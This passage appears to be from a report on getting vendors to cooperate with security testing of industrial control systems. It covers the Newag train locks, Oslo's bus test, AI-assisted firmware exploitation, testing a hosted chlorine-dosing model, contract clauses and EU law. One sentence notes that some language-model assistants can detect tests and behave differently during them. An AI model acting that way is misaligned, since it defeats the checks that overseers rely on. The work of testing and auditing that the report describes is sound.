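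Hackers got a Polish manufacturer's trains running after two months of analysing the software. Spider's Web's *Polski producent pociągów pozywa hakerów. Firma ma tupet po tym co robiła* (2026) explains that they reported code that immobilised a train if it stood still for too many days or if its GPS position matched an independent workshop. An acceptance test would almost certainly have missed this, because a new train hasn't yet been to anyone else's workshop.

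Newag denies that it programmed any such locks and says an audit it commissioned found no sign of them. Its president suggested that a competitor might have interfered with the software, according to Railway Technology. Both sides have a commercial interest, since SPS competes with Newag for repair work and paid for the original analysis. iFixit, which campaigns for the right to repair, reports in *Polish Train Maker Is Suing the Hackers Who Exposed Its Anti-Repair Tricks* that three more trains later locked up and that Newag at first refused to unlock them.

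Newag sued SPS and the individual analysts. *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* (Krechetov and Savenkova, 2024) reported the first case, in Warsaw, that July. Newag wants more than 6.4 million zlotys there for copyright infringement and unfair competition, and more than 5.1 million in a second case in Gdańsk, mainly for harm to its reputation. Neither case appears to have produced a judgment. In wPolityce's *Newag vs. Matysiak. Gigant zabrał głos ws. immunitetu posłanki*, the company says both are continuing. It has also asked the Polish parliament to lift the immunity of Paulina Matysiak, a member who repeated the allegations, so that it can take her to court.

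One of Newag's arguments matters to anyone who wants to examine software without changing it. According to Techdirt's *Train Maker Sues Hackers For Exposing Dodgy Efforts To Make Train Repairs*, Newag claims both that the analysts endangered passengers by modifying the software and that they never modified it. Newag argues that EU law permits reverse engineering only to fix errors, so analysts who changed nothing had no right to do it. Techdirt is openly hostile to Newag and takes this account from iFixit. Still, if a court accepted the argument, an operator that reverse engineered a controller's software only to check whether it was safe might have less protection than one that repaired it. Spider's Web interprets the EU court's past judgments more generously, as allowing analysis for security and compatibility too.

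### Two buses in a disused mine

Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo and the surrounding region, tested two electric buses in the summer of 2025, a new Yutong from China and a three-year-old VDL from the Netherlands. It tested them in a disused mine to keep them off the mobile network, according to electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (2025).

Yutong probably didn't know about the test in advance. MojaNorwegia's *China Could Shut Down Buses in Oslo. Test Reveals Major Security Risks* (2025) reports that Ruter moved the buses in secret, and Nahverkehrs-praxis' *Norway stages European ‘Cyberbus-Gate’* describes the cover story as a film shoot.

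The VDL couldn't receive software updates remotely, but the Yutong could, through a Romanian SIM card that also gave the manufacturer access to the control system for the battery and power supply. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* concludes that Yutong could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable. Testers also found vulnerabilities in an update platform that Yutong uses, and the platform's supplier has since dealt with them.

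Some coverage went further than the findings. A report in Fortune (2025) opens by stating that the test showed the manufacturer could turn the buses off, but omits Ruter's qualifier "in theory". Yutong denies that it could do so even in theory, saying that updates need the operator's approval and don't affect the vehicle's controls, according to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*. Ruter has shown that a route to the power system exists, but not that anyone has used it.

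Ruter also had to correct its initial announcement that the buses' cameras weren't connected to the internet. Ruter's *How we work with preparedness and security*, updated in June 2026, explains that the cameras do send images over the internet, through a system fitted later, but only to the bus operators. Even a careful test of two vehicles can get a basic fact wrong, which is one reason to repeat the test. Ruter planned to test more vehicles in 2026.

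The most useful finding for a plant is that the Yutong bus had only one outside connection to its critical functions, which made the bus easy to isolate. Ruter now delays incoming signals so that it can inspect updates before they reach the bus. A water plant could delay and inspect its gateway's firmware updates too, but not updates to the dosing model, which runs on the vendor's side of the connection.

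### AI makes firmware analysis cheaper

Dragon Sector needed three specialists and two months. Few utilities could pay for that, but the cost is falling. In October 2026, *Firmware to Root in 30 Minutes* (Zaltzman, 2026) tested how quickly an AI agent could reproduce three flaws that the security company Claroty had published in Danfoss refrigeration controllers. The agent used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a modest model by current standards. It had the public descriptions of the flaws and the firmware, which anyone could download from Danfoss's website, but not Claroty's original research.

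The work took about 28 minutes and $6 of AI usage, and ended with full control of a controller in the laboratory. The agent reproduced two of the three flaws on its own. It confidently pursued the wrong approach to the third until a researcher redirected it.

This task was much easier than Dragon Sector's because the kinds of flaws to look for were already known. The $6 cost also excludes the researcher's time. If a utility had an AI agent analyze its gateway's firmware without an expert to check the findings, the agent could convincingly report a flaw that doesn't exist or miss a real one. Even so, the result suggests that a small consultancy could soon offer checks that used to require a specialist laboratory, at least for unencrypted firmware it can obtain.

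Testing has become easier for attackers too. Zaltzman found thousands of potentially exposed controllers on the internet, and wrote the study in the week that attackers targeting Danfoss systems disrupted supermarket refrigeration in France. Nobody has confirmed how they got in. If a manufacturer responds by hiding its firmware, it may hold back customers more than attackers. A determined attacker can often buy a device and extract the software, while a customer may hesitate to breach the licence.

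### Why vendors refuse

Vendors have good reasons to keep testers away from a running plant. A scan that crashes an old PLC could stop the chlorine pump, and the operator might then blame the vendor. Newag made a similar point when it called hacking a threat to railway safety. This objection is strong against tests on live equipment and changes to working software, but weak against analysis of a copy, which can't hurt passengers or water customers.

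Trade secrets justify withholding some things, such as a model's weights. A competitor that obtained the weights would have most of the product, so few vendors will give them to a town utility. Testing through the interface reveals much less, because the utility sees only the answers it already pays for. A vendor may still want to limit the number of requests, since a competitor can use a large collection of answers to train an imitation.

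A vendor's best reason to refuse testing is the risk to other customers. The chlorine service may handle several utilities' data on the same servers, and a tester who broke out of one account could reach another utility's records. A separate test copy with no real data would solve this, but only the vendor can create one. A vendor that forbids tests on the shared service and won't supply a copy has ruled out security testing of the service. The utility can use an audit clause to settle testing rights before the purchase. Afterwards, it can still test its own equipment and the service's answers in normal use.

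### Test reports and certificates

A vendor that refuses access will often offer its own test report instead. The report can be useful, because the vendor knows the product and can run tests that no customer could afford. But the vendor chose the scenarios and decided which results to include. A report that a dosing model was accurate in 99% of trials is of little use unless it gives the model version, the type of water and the size of the errors in the other 1%. If the trials used river water in a warm country, the results may reveal little about how the model would perform at a plant that draws from a cold reservoir.

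An outside auditor helps, but less if the vendor sets the terms of the audit. Newag described the auditor of its trains only as an expert from a scientific institution. To weigh that audit against Dragon Sector's findings, a reader would need to know which trains the expert examined and whether they ran the same software version as the trains that had stopped in the workshops.

A certificate gives a buyer some assurance that an outside body checked the product or the vendor's processes against a standard. It applies to a defined product and list of requirements, and Wetzels and colleagues found that certified industrial products can still have trivial flaws. It is also unlikely to cover the integrator's combination of products, so the PLC and the gateway could both hold valid certificates while the connection between them accepts a setpoint from anyone.

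### Testing again after every change

A test result goes out of date sooner for a hosted model than for a PLC, whose firmware stays the same until someone installs an update. The provider can replace the model overnight, and the new version may mishandle a reading that the old one handled correctly, even if it is better on average.

Software developers handle this with regression tests, which they repeat after each change to find out whether something that used to work has stopped working. For the chlorine service, the routine could run as follows, with invented limits that a real plant's engineers would replace with their own:

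1. Write a fixed set of scenarios from the plant's history and known hazards. It might include a normal night, a storm that doubles the flow, an analyser stuck on one value, a missing reading and the coldest week on record.
2. Decide what counts as a pass before running anything. Here, the setpoint has to stay between 0.6 and 1.4 milligrams per litre and move by no more than 0.2 in ten minutes.
3. Run the set with the replies going to a spare PLC, and save the results with the date and, if the vendor supplies it, the model version.
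4. Run it again after every change to the model, the add-on, the gateway or the plant's own sensors. Vendors don't always announce changes, so run a few of the scenarios every night as well.
5. If any scenario fails, return the pump to its ordinary control rule until the service passes the whole set.

The utility should keep some scenarios private, because a vendor that knows them all could tune the service to pass. It should also find out whether the service learns from the readings it receives. An optimiser that learns this way might treat the invented storm as a real one, so it would need a separate test copy. Because it keeps changing, there may also be no clear point at which to retest it.

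A fixed set is good at detecting change, but it can't show how often the service will fail in normal use, because somebody chose the scenarios. To estimate that, the utility could draw 300 sets of readings at random from its historian and count the unsafe setpoints. Suppose there are none. If *p* is the true failure rate and the trials are independent, the chance of 300 clean results is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

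(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.0099

The utility can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. For any run with no failures, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

The service sets a dose 288 times a day, so a one per cent rate would mean almost three unsafe setpoints a day, which the result does not rule out. To be equally confident of fewer than one a month, the utility would need about 26,000 clean trials (3 × 288 × 30), which would take 43 hours at six seconds each. The vendor may limit how many requests a customer can send, or mistake that many for an attempt to copy the model. The utility would also have to repeat the trials for each new version.

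The calculation requires the 300 trials to be independent. Readings taken five minutes apart are nearly identical, so 300 of them from one calm afternoon are closer to a single trial. The trials also have to resemble future conditions, which historical readings may not do after a drought or a change of water source. Assistants built on language models are harder to test because some models can detect tests and may behave differently during them.

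The 1% limit also doesn't apply to attacks. An intruder who can falsify the analyser's readings won't choose them at random, and needs to find only one that produces a dangerous dose.

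## Contract terms for when a vendor may not cooperate

A vendor has the most reason to allow testing and grant an operator's other requests while it is still trying to make the sale. Once a plant depends on the product, the vendor can refuse the same requests at much less risk.

### How an operator loses its leverage

In what economists call the hold-up problem, one party spends money on something that is useful only with a particular partner. The partner can then demand better terms, because the first party would waste that money by leaving. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) argues that opportunism becomes a real possibility once a party has made such an investment.

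Suppose two vendors each offer the town utility a chlorine-dosing service for $40,000 a year. The utility chooses one and spends $150,000 connecting it to the PLC, tuning it and training staff. When the contract comes up for renewal five years later, the rival still charges $40,000, but switching would cost another $150,000. Ignoring interest, the most the first vendor can charge before the utility would save money by leaving is

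*p* = *r* + *S*/*T* = 40,000 + 150,000/5 = $70,000 a year

where *r* is the rival's price, *S* the cost of switching and *T* the length of the new contract in years.

A refusal to cooperate works like a price rise. If the vendor keeps its $40,000 price but won't hand over logs, and not having them costs the utility less than $30,000 a year, the utility will probably accept the refusal. Before signing the first contract, the utility could have rejected an uncooperative vendor at no extra cost, because it would have had to spend the $150,000 with either vendor. The calculation leaves out reputation, which may discourage a vendor from refusing if it wants to sell to other towns.

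CISA's interviews with plant operators, published in February 2026, show some of the costs buyers face after a purchase. CISA asked operators in water, transport, chemicals, energy and food why they rarely use the secure versions of industrial protocols, which have existed since the early 2000s and let a device check who sent a command. According to Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on*, operators said that upgrading a component to support secure communication can cost as much as the original component, sometimes with licence fees on top. They also have to pay for training and managing digital certificates. Many preferred to divide up their networks and monitor them, because those costs were easier to predict and justify.

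Some vendor charges cover real expenses, since signing messages takes computing power and someone has to pay for the hardware. A fee to turn on a security function in equipment the plant already owns is a clearer example of hold-up. GovWin's *Contractor Implications of CISA's OT Cybersecurity Guidance* (2026) lists such fees among the barriers CISA documented. It also mentions an asset owner that had to remove an entire architecture after the vendor of its proprietary technology went out of business. The interviews concerned communication protocols, not AI, and the published accounts don't give the frequency of either problem.

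### Promises and powers

A contract can require the vendor to help, or give the operator the means to manage without the vendor. The difference matters because no contract can cover every future dispute. The economists Grossman and Hart argued that when listing every specific right is too costly, it may be best for one party to buy all the rights the contract doesn't mention. They defined ownership as the purchase of these leftover rights. If the contract for the water plant's gateway doesn't specify who may copy its memory after an incident, whoever has the administrator password will in practice decide.

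A useful test for any term is whether it would still work if nobody at the vendor were there to act on it. The table applies this test to ten terms an operator might seek.

| Term | Trigger | What the operator has if the vendor does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of vulnerabilities | The vendor receives a credible report | A claim for breach, if it ever finds out |
| Log export | None; it runs all the time | Every record up to the last export |
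| Testing without loss of warranty | The operator's decision | Tests of the equipment on its own site |
| AI off switch | The operator's decision | A plant that runs without the AI |
| Notice of model changes | A planned change | Nothing, unless its gateway rejects unknown versions |
| Withheld payment | Evidence is missing on the due date | The money |
| Escrow | The vendor closes or ends support | The last deposit, if it is complete |
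| Repair by others | The operator's decision | A repairable product, if it already has the passwords and tools |
| Exit help | The contract ends | Whatever data and settings it has already copied |
| Duties for the model provider | The equipment vendor signs its supply contract | Usually nothing |

An operator can borrow wording for some of these terms from public buyers. One source is the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025). Another is *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a clause that the US General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for federal agencies, has drafted for its contracts. GSA's draft dates from March 2026, and it published a revised draft in June.

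### Notices and logs

A deadline for disclosing vulnerabilities needs a starting point that the vendor doesn't control. If the deadline depends on when the vendor "confirms" a flaw, a vendor that disputes every report never has to send a notice. It should instead run from when the vendor receives a credible report, and the vendor should also have to disclose flaws that have no patch yet. GSA's March draft similarly would require contractors to report a "confirmed or suspected" security incident within 72 hours of discovering it and to provide daily updates until they resolve it.

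The operator still can't detect a breach of this duty, because it receives no notice whether the vendor knows of no flaws or is withholding one. A partial solution is to require the vendor to sign a statement every quarter that lists known, unfixed flaws or declares that it knows of none. The operator will notice if the statement doesn't arrive, and a false statement is easier to prove than a failure to disclose.

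Under the Commission's clauses, the supplier keeps the logs it controls for the length of the contract and hands them over at the end. The clauses make real-time access optional. A plant should take that option and copy the logs off the supplier's servers before anything goes wrong, because a supplier that has closed down won't hand them over.

GSA's March draft requires tools that export data in open formats such as JSON or XML, with enough description for another system to rebuild the data. It also requires contractors to preserve logs for at least 90 days from a security incident. That may be too short when the chlorine dose drifts slowly, so a plant's contract should start that period on the day the operator reports the problem and prohibit routine deletion before then. Exports can also stop without anyone noticing, so the operator's own system should raise an alarm when a day's file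 doesn't arrive.

### Changes to the model

*GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) describes the revised federal draft's deadlines for reporting changes. The contractor would give 30 days' written notice before a planned material change, including a new model or a new company in the supply chain. It would have seven days to report any change it finds has weakened safety guardrails or made outputs less truthful. For emergency changes, it would have to give notice immediately and describe how to reverse them.

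These deadlines apply only if the model provider tells the vendor about a change and the vendor considers it material. A stronger term requires the version number in every reply and allows the operator's gateway to reject any version the operator hasn't accepted. If the provider replaces the chlorine model overnight, the gateway discards the new model's replies and the pump returns to its ordinary control rule. Staff can then run their regression tests before accepting the new version.

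For this to work smoothly, the operator needs access to both the old and new versions at once. Under GSA's March draft, the provider would only have to make a "reasonable effort" to offer 30 days of overlap for major versions and 15 for minor ones. Even 15 days would be ample for the 43 hours of trials in the earlier example. The term fails if the provider withdraws the old version early or changes the model without changing its version number. Running a few fixed scenarios every night may catch the second problem.

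### Testing, switching off and repair

A vendor that permitted testing may still blame the test when a controller breaks months later. The contract should keep the warranty in force unless the vendor shows that the test caused the fault. It should also name the licence and the support agreement, because either may contain its own ban on testing.

For hosted services, the Commission's model clauses let the buyer audit the supplier once a year and after any substantial modification. The supplier has to make staff available for interviews and open its premises. The buyer pays the auditor, and pays the supplier a reasonable fee unless the audit finds a breach. GSA's drafts instead let the government run automated tests on the service with its own benchmarks, which it doesn't have to show the contractor.

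The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association whose members include OpenAI and Siemens Industry Software, objects that undisclosed tests with no limits on scope or frequency could disrupt operations and expose intellectual property. It wants reasonable notice and publicly documented benchmarks. A plant could reasonably tell the vendor when it will test and how many requests it will send, particularly on servers shared with other customers, and still keep its test questions private.

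A right to switch off the AI is less useful if the vendor has moved an ordinary function, such as alarm handling, into the AI feature, because switching off the AI then disables that function too. The contract should list the functions that must keep working with the AI off, and staff should try the switch during the acceptance test, while the vendor is still waiting for payment. The contract should also state what fee is due while the AI is off. GSA's March draft lets the government suspend use of an AI system until the contractor fixes performance problems, but doesn't say whether the government keeps paying during the suspension.

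The option to switch off AI features is an ordinary request. The Business Software Alliance itself gives the example of a work management platform whose AI features can be disabled without affecting the core contract. An optimiser built into a process controller may be harder to separate.

The right to repair a product, or to hire someone else to do it, depends on what the operator already has on site, so the vendor should hand over administrator passwords, engineering software and service manuals at acceptance. Dragon Sector's account of the Polish trains suggests another useful term, a vendor's warranty that no software will disable the product because of its location, the date or the identity of the last repairer. GovWin reports that CISA found inadequate contracts with integrators had contributed to insecurity, so the same terms belong in the integrator's contract. With these terms, a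 local engineering firm can maintain the gateway and PLC, but it can't repair a model on someone else's server.

### Money, escrow and exit

Withholding payment works without a lawsuit because the operator already has the money. Suppose the utility keeps back 10% of the purchase price until it has received an SBOM, a restorable backup, a sample log and a demonstration of the off switch. If the backup doesn't restore, the utility keeps the 10%. It loses this leverage once it pays the final instalment, so it should hold back further instalments for evidence due later, such as the annual test report. If the utility pays for a subscription a year in advance, it has nothing to withhold.

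A vendor may suspend the service if the operator withholds payment. The contract can forbid suspension during a dispute, much as the Commission's clauses prevent a supplier from suspending its duties over an audit fee. But a vendor that breaks the contract can still cut the connection, so an operator shouldn't withhold payment for a service it can't operate without.

In an escrow agreement, the vendor deposits its source code and other materials with an independent agent, who releases them if the vendor closes, drops the product or stops supporting it. A deposit for the chlorine service would need the model weights, the software that prepares the readings, the tools for building the program, and any keys or licences needed to run the service. The vendor should renew the deposit with every version. The arrangement can fail before anything is released if the vendor stops sending updates or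 disputes that the conditions for release have been met. The equipment vendor can't deposit a model that belongs to someone else.

Critics of escrow object that a town utility couldn't run the model even if it had every file. They are mostly right about large language models, which would require specialised hardware, engineers and someone to maintain security. A small dosing model that uses a few measurements may run on an ordinary computer, and a consultant could probably keep it running long enough for the utility to arrange a replacement. The operator can test whether this would work by paying someone to rebuild the service from the deposit once a year. If the rebuild fails or costs too much, the operator should stop paying for that part of the escrow.

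The most useful files are often the PLC program, alarm limits, network settings and the mapping between sensors and software. The operator doesn't need an escrow agent for these, because it can require the vendor to supply them at delivery and after every change, then lock a copy in its own cabinet.

An operator most needs exit help, such as moving data to a new vendor or running two systems in parallel, when its relationship with the old vendor has failed, which is also when that vendor has the least reason to provide it. Fixing the price of this help in the contract stops the vendor from raising it at exit, but doesn't help if the vendor is bankrupt. Under the Commission's clauses, the buyer can request its datasets at any time, in a common format it chooses, and an optional clause requires the supplier to provide what the buyer needs to manage the system's risks alone after the contract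 ends. An operator should use such rights every year and try loading the exported data into another system.

Making it easier to leave the vendor also strengthens every other term while the contract is running. In the earlier example, if open formats and current documentation cut the cost of switching from $150,000 to $50,000, the vendor's room to raise the price or withhold help falls from $30,000 a year to $10,000.

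### Duties passed down to the model provider

An operator with no contract with the model provider can ask the equipment vendor to put the same duties in the vendor's own supply contract, which is known as flow-down. The June federal draft has separate flow-down clauses for companies that develop, host or adapt a language model, or deliver the finished service. The prime contractor could instead obtain an attestation, a signed statement that the supplier has met the requirements.

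Vendors have responded that they can't impose such terms. The Business Software Alliance calls them "flow ups", because contractors generally have no leverage over model developers and don't usually sign a separate agreement with them for each government contract. It adds that developers of open-source models won't agree to special terms under any circumstances. PSC (2026), an association of federal contractors, also calls the duties for developers of open-weight models unworkable.

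The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) explains that contractors often lack the "technical access or contractual leverage" to make a provider comply. The Coalition wants a safe harbour that would free contractors from liability when a provider refuses to change its terms, disclose proprietary information or otherwise cooperate.

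These groups represent sellers who want fewer duties, but their account is plausible and fits the town utility's position further down the same chain. The proposed safe harbour would be bad for a plant because it would write the cooperation assumption into the contract and leave the whole risk with the buyer, who has even less access to the provider than the vendor does. A vendor that can't bind its provider can still choose a different one, test the model itself or build the service to work without the model.

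The Business Software Alliance proposes that vendors disclose which language models they use, so customers can decide whether to accept them. Disclosure alone doesn't give the utility access to any logs, but it lets the utility read the model provider's published retention periods before signing and decide not to buy.

### Rewriting a weak clause

Many of these weaknesses appear together in a sentence such as "Vendor will reasonably cooperate in security investigations." It has no deadline and doesn't specify what the vendor should deliver. A vendor that sends one polite email after three weeks could claim to have complied. An operator might replace it with the following wording, which a lawyer would need to adapt to local law:

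> When the Operator reports an unexplained setpoint or control command, the Vendor shall, within four hours, stop the deletion of all Service records dated from 30 days before the event onwards. Within 72 hours of the report, the Vendor shall deliver, in a documented format that the Operator can read without the Vendor's software: (a) every model input and output from the six hours before and after the event; (b) the model and software versions in use; (c) a list of every account that had administrator access; and (d) for any record it lacks, the name of the company that holds it and a copy of the Vendor's request for it. The Vendor may remove other customers' data but shall mark each removal. If any item is still missing after 72 hours, Service fees stop accruing until the Vendor delivers it, and in any claim between the parties, the Service is presumed to have caused the event unless the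 Vendor proves otherwise. From the time of its report, the Operator may disconnect the Service, run the plant without it, copy and examine any equipment on its site, and hire others to do so. The Operator needs no consent, and these acts do not reduce any warranty, licence or support right.

Under these terms, after the chlorine setpoint jumped at 2:14, the utility would have reported the event at 8:00 and disconnected the service under paragraph 4. If the equipment vendor cooperated, the utility would have the model's full inputs three days later and could see whether someone had added the wrong dosing table. If the vendor sent nothing, the utility still wouldn't know the cause, but it would have stopped paying and its plant would be safe. The presumption also changes the vendor's incentives, since missing logs would hurt the vendor's case instead of the utility's.

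The fees stop because the service is no longer acceptable, which is easier to defend in court than a large penalty, though local rules differ. The presumption does little against a vendor with no assets. If a vendor refuses to sign it, the operator could concede it in negotiation and keep paragraph 4, which puts almost no burden on an honest vendor.

### What the published models leave out

| Matter | EU clauses for high-risk AI | US federal draft, June 2026 |
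|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Those the parties describe in an annex | Language models that process government data, with exceptions |
| Logs | Supplier keeps them; live access is optional | Records of processing that leave out the government's data |
| Buyer's checks | Yearly audit, or after a substantial modification | Automated tests with private benchmarks |
| Model changes | New assessment and updated documents after a substantial modification | 30 days' notice of planned material changes |
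| Model provider | Supplier describes third-party tools and their contract terms | Flow-down clauses or attestations |
| Failure to comply | A deadline, then default | Suspension of use; termination in some cases |

The EU clauses have the better remedy for a supplier that doesn't respond. If an audit finds defects and the supplier misses the buyer's deadline for fixing them, the supplier is automatically in default. But the clauses don't cover payment or liability, so the consequences of default depend on the rest of the contract. The procurement scholar Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, calls the clauses an empty regulatory shell. For example, the article on accuracy and cybersecurity refers to annexes that the buyer has to fill in. Sanchez-Graells expects buyers with little expertise to accept whatever the supplier proposes for the annexes,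 while the few buyers able to write good ones hardly need the model clauses.

That criticism is fair for a town utility that copies the clauses and leaves the annexes to its vendor. It matters less for a group of utilities that writes one good annex on chlorine dosing and shares it. Private companies can also use the clauses, as IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement* notes, though their use is voluntary.

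The federal draft fits industrial plants less well than its detail suggests. In June, GSA narrowed it from AI systems in general to language models, which would exclude a dosing model that handles only numbers. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes two further exceptions, for models embedded in common commercial products and for uses incidental to the main purchase. An assistant inside a control system might fall under either. The logging rule is also meant to protect confidential data, so it keeps that data out of the audit log. A similar log at the water plant would show that the service processed a reading at 2:14 but not what the reading was.

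The draft is still a proposal. GSA asked for comments by August 3 before deciding on further action (*General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology*, 2026).

The US energy sector has older contract wording that suits control equipment better. In 2014, an industry working group supported by the Department of Energy published procurement language for energy delivery systems. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned electric utilities, later published model clauses that follow the six matters in CIP-013. A vendor that signs such clauses must answer the requests that the utility is obliged to make. The 2014 language leaves many deadlines for the parties to negotiate and wasn't written with hosted models that change overnight in mind. A plant could start from the energy wording for its PLC and gateway, then add the federal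 draft's notice periods and the Commission's audit terms for the AI service.

### What AI vendors actually sign

The best available figures come from TermScout, a company that rates technology contracts. Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* compares its data on AI vendors with figures for ordinary software sold as an online service.

| Contract term | AI vendors | Online software generally |
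|---|---|---|
| Caps the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Warrants that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Commits the vendor to obey all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |
| Claims rights to customer data beyond what the service needs | 92% | 63% |

Liability caps are nearly as common in ordinary software contracts as in AI contracts. The difference in warranties is larger and matters more to a plant, because without a warranty that the product matches its documentation, a utility may struggle to show that a dose of 2.5 milligrams per litre breached the contract.

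Mack doesn't give the number of AI contracts, and the sample isn't specific to industrial vendors, whose negotiated contracts may be better. TermScout leaves AI-specific clauses out of its favourability scores because the market has no settled benchmark for them, according to its *Evaluating AI Contract Terms When Standards Don't Exist*. If a vendor rejects a request for model-change notices as "not market standard", the operator can fairly reply that no standard exists yet.

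The size of a vendor's liability cap determines how much its promise to cooperate is worth. Law firm Bennett Jones' *The Hidden Hazards of Vendor AI Terms and Conditions* observes that vendors' caps rarely exceed the value of the contract, while customers often have no cap. If *L* is the vendor's cap and *q* is the chance that the utility sues and wins, breaking the promise costs the vendor at most about *qL*, apart from legal fees and lost business. If the cap is one year's fees of $40,000 and *q* is 0.5, that is 0.5 × $40,000 = $20,000. A vendor whose logs could expose it to $2 million in claims from other customers would save money by withholding the logs. Some legal systems don't enforce a cap against a deliberate breach, but the utility would have to prove that the breach was deliberate.

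A higher cap for particular failures narrows this gap. The National Law Review describes "supercaps", which are set at a multiple of the general cap for harms such as data breaches. Morgan Lewis' *AI Deliverables and Liability* (2026) suggests keeping ordinary defects under the general cap, with correction as the first remedy, and setting separate or higher caps for risks such as breaches of confidentiality. An operator could add failure to deliver incident records to that list. Morgan Lewis would also leave the customer responsible for decisions based on flawed inputs it supplied. At the water plant, the vendor could use such a term to blame the analyser, so the utility would need its own record of the readings.

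Damages can't return a process to a safe state or undo an explosion or a poisoning, however high the liability cap. They may arrive years later, and the people harmed may not be parties to the contract. An operator with limited bargaining power therefore has good reason to negotiate terms on the off switch, the passwords and the right to reject a new model before it negotiates damages. Liability terms still affect how carefully a vendor behaves before an incident.

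### Buyers too small to negotiate

A large vendor may well refuse to rewrite its contract for a town utility that is only a $40,000 customer. Even the US government has had to make concessions. After industry criticised its March draft, GSA narrowed its licence to use contractors' AI, protected source code and model weights from disclosure, and capped contractors' liability for the cost of removing a system. But it kept its right to run its own tests and to suspend use, and expanded the duty to give notice of changes. A smaller buyer may find those terms easier to win, although vendors are still contesting some of them.

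Small utilities can also buy together. If 20 towns issue one tender for the chlorine service, the contract is worth $800,000 a year, and a $30,000 legal bill costs each town $1,500. The vendor negotiates once instead of 20 times, which gives it a reason to take part. But all 20 towns may then depend on the same vendor, so one failure would affect them all. They can reduce this risk by agreeing on common terms and letting each town choose among several vendors that accept them.

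A utility that has to buy alone can attach a short set of standard terms to its tender and reject bids that don't meet them. It should choose terms that cost the vendor little, such as administrator passwords, a local off switch, a backup after every change and a version number in each reply. A sales team can approve these more easily than unlimited liability, and most of them remain useful after the vendor stops responding.

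If every bidder refuses, the utility can buy the PLC without the AI feature. The savings it gives up may be substantial, since K-water's system is credited with cutting chemical use by 19%. But chlorine plants ran on simple control rules long before AI, and a utility that can comfortably keep using them has the strongest negotiating position.

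## Laws that oblige vendors to cooperate

A utility too small to negotiate with a vendor may get help from the law, which can bind companies that never signed a contract with the utility. The European Union has four laws that require vendors to help in some way with industrial equipment. Two of them changed in July 2026, when the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The United States has no close equivalent, and its main law on sharing threat information protects companies that choose to share but does not require them to.

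| Duty | Who owes it | Applies from | Who gets the help | Penalty for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act: report exploited flaws | Manufacturer | September 11, 2026 | National response teams, ENISA, affected users | Up to €15 million or 2.5% of turnover |
| Cyber Resilience Act: fix flaws and supply updates | Manufacturer | December 11, 2027 | Users | The same, or removal from the market |
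| AI Act: keep logs | Company that sells the AI system | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 | Mainly regulators | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| AI Act: supply technical help | Suppliers of models and components | The same dates | The company that sells the AI system | The same as for logs |
| Machinery Regulation: record safety software | Machine manufacturer | January 20, 2027 | National authorities | Each country decides |
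| Data Act: hand over machine data | Company that holds the data | September 12, 2025 | The machine's user | Each country decides |
| US information-sharing law | Nobody | In force until December 11, 2026 | Government and other companies | None |

### Reporting flaws that attackers already use

Article 14 of the Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are exploiting, as well as severe security incidents, such as an intruder adding malicious code to an update. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) sets out the deadlines, which start when the manufacturer becomes aware of the problem. An early warning is due within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. The final report on a vulnerability is due 14 days after a fix or mitigation becomes available.

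Manufacturers file these reports on a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Each report goes to ENISA and to the national response team in the country where the manufacturer makes most of its product security decisions. That team forwards it to its counterparts wherever the product is sold.

Operators don't receive these reports, but the manufacturer has to notify affected users and, where appropriate, all users. Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers* lists no deadline in hours for this notice. A manufacturer that sold a PLC through an integrator may not know which utility owns it. If the manufacturer fails to tell users in time, Article 14 allows the response team to tell them but doesn't require it to.

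According to Mondaq's *Preparing For The EU Cyber Resilience Act*, manufacturers must report a vulnerability only if they have reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it, so flaws found through good-faith research don't normally count. The flaws that Wetzels and colleagues reported would be exempt until someone used them in an attack. Evidence of an attack often has to come from the victim, and many plants don't monitor their networks well enough to supply it.

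The platform was still not live on June 29, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *With Reporting Due on 11 September 2026, ENISA's Single Reporting Platform* (2026), and ENISA launched it on the day the reporting duty began. Manufacturers have to type each notification into a web form, and the platform doesn't yet accept voluntary reports of near misses. A manufacturer that picks the wrong national team may have to file again, but Mondaq's *It's LIVE* (2026) found no official list of factors for choosing the right one. ENISA doesn't appear to have published any figures on the reports yet, so it is too early to judge whether operators now hear about attacks sooner.

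National market surveillance authorities enforce the Act, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products*. *It's LIVE*, written by lawyers, treats the reporting duty as enforceable from the first day. However, the Act's article on fines isn't among the provisions that took effect early, so manufacturers may not risk the full penalty until December 2027. Small companies are exempt from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline.

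Even an unlikely fine could matter more to a vendor than a contract claim. In the earlier example, a liability cap limited the expected cost of a broken promise to about $20,000. A 1% chance of a €15 million fine has an expected cost of €150,000, although the first fines will probably be well below the maximum.

### Could early reporting help attackers?

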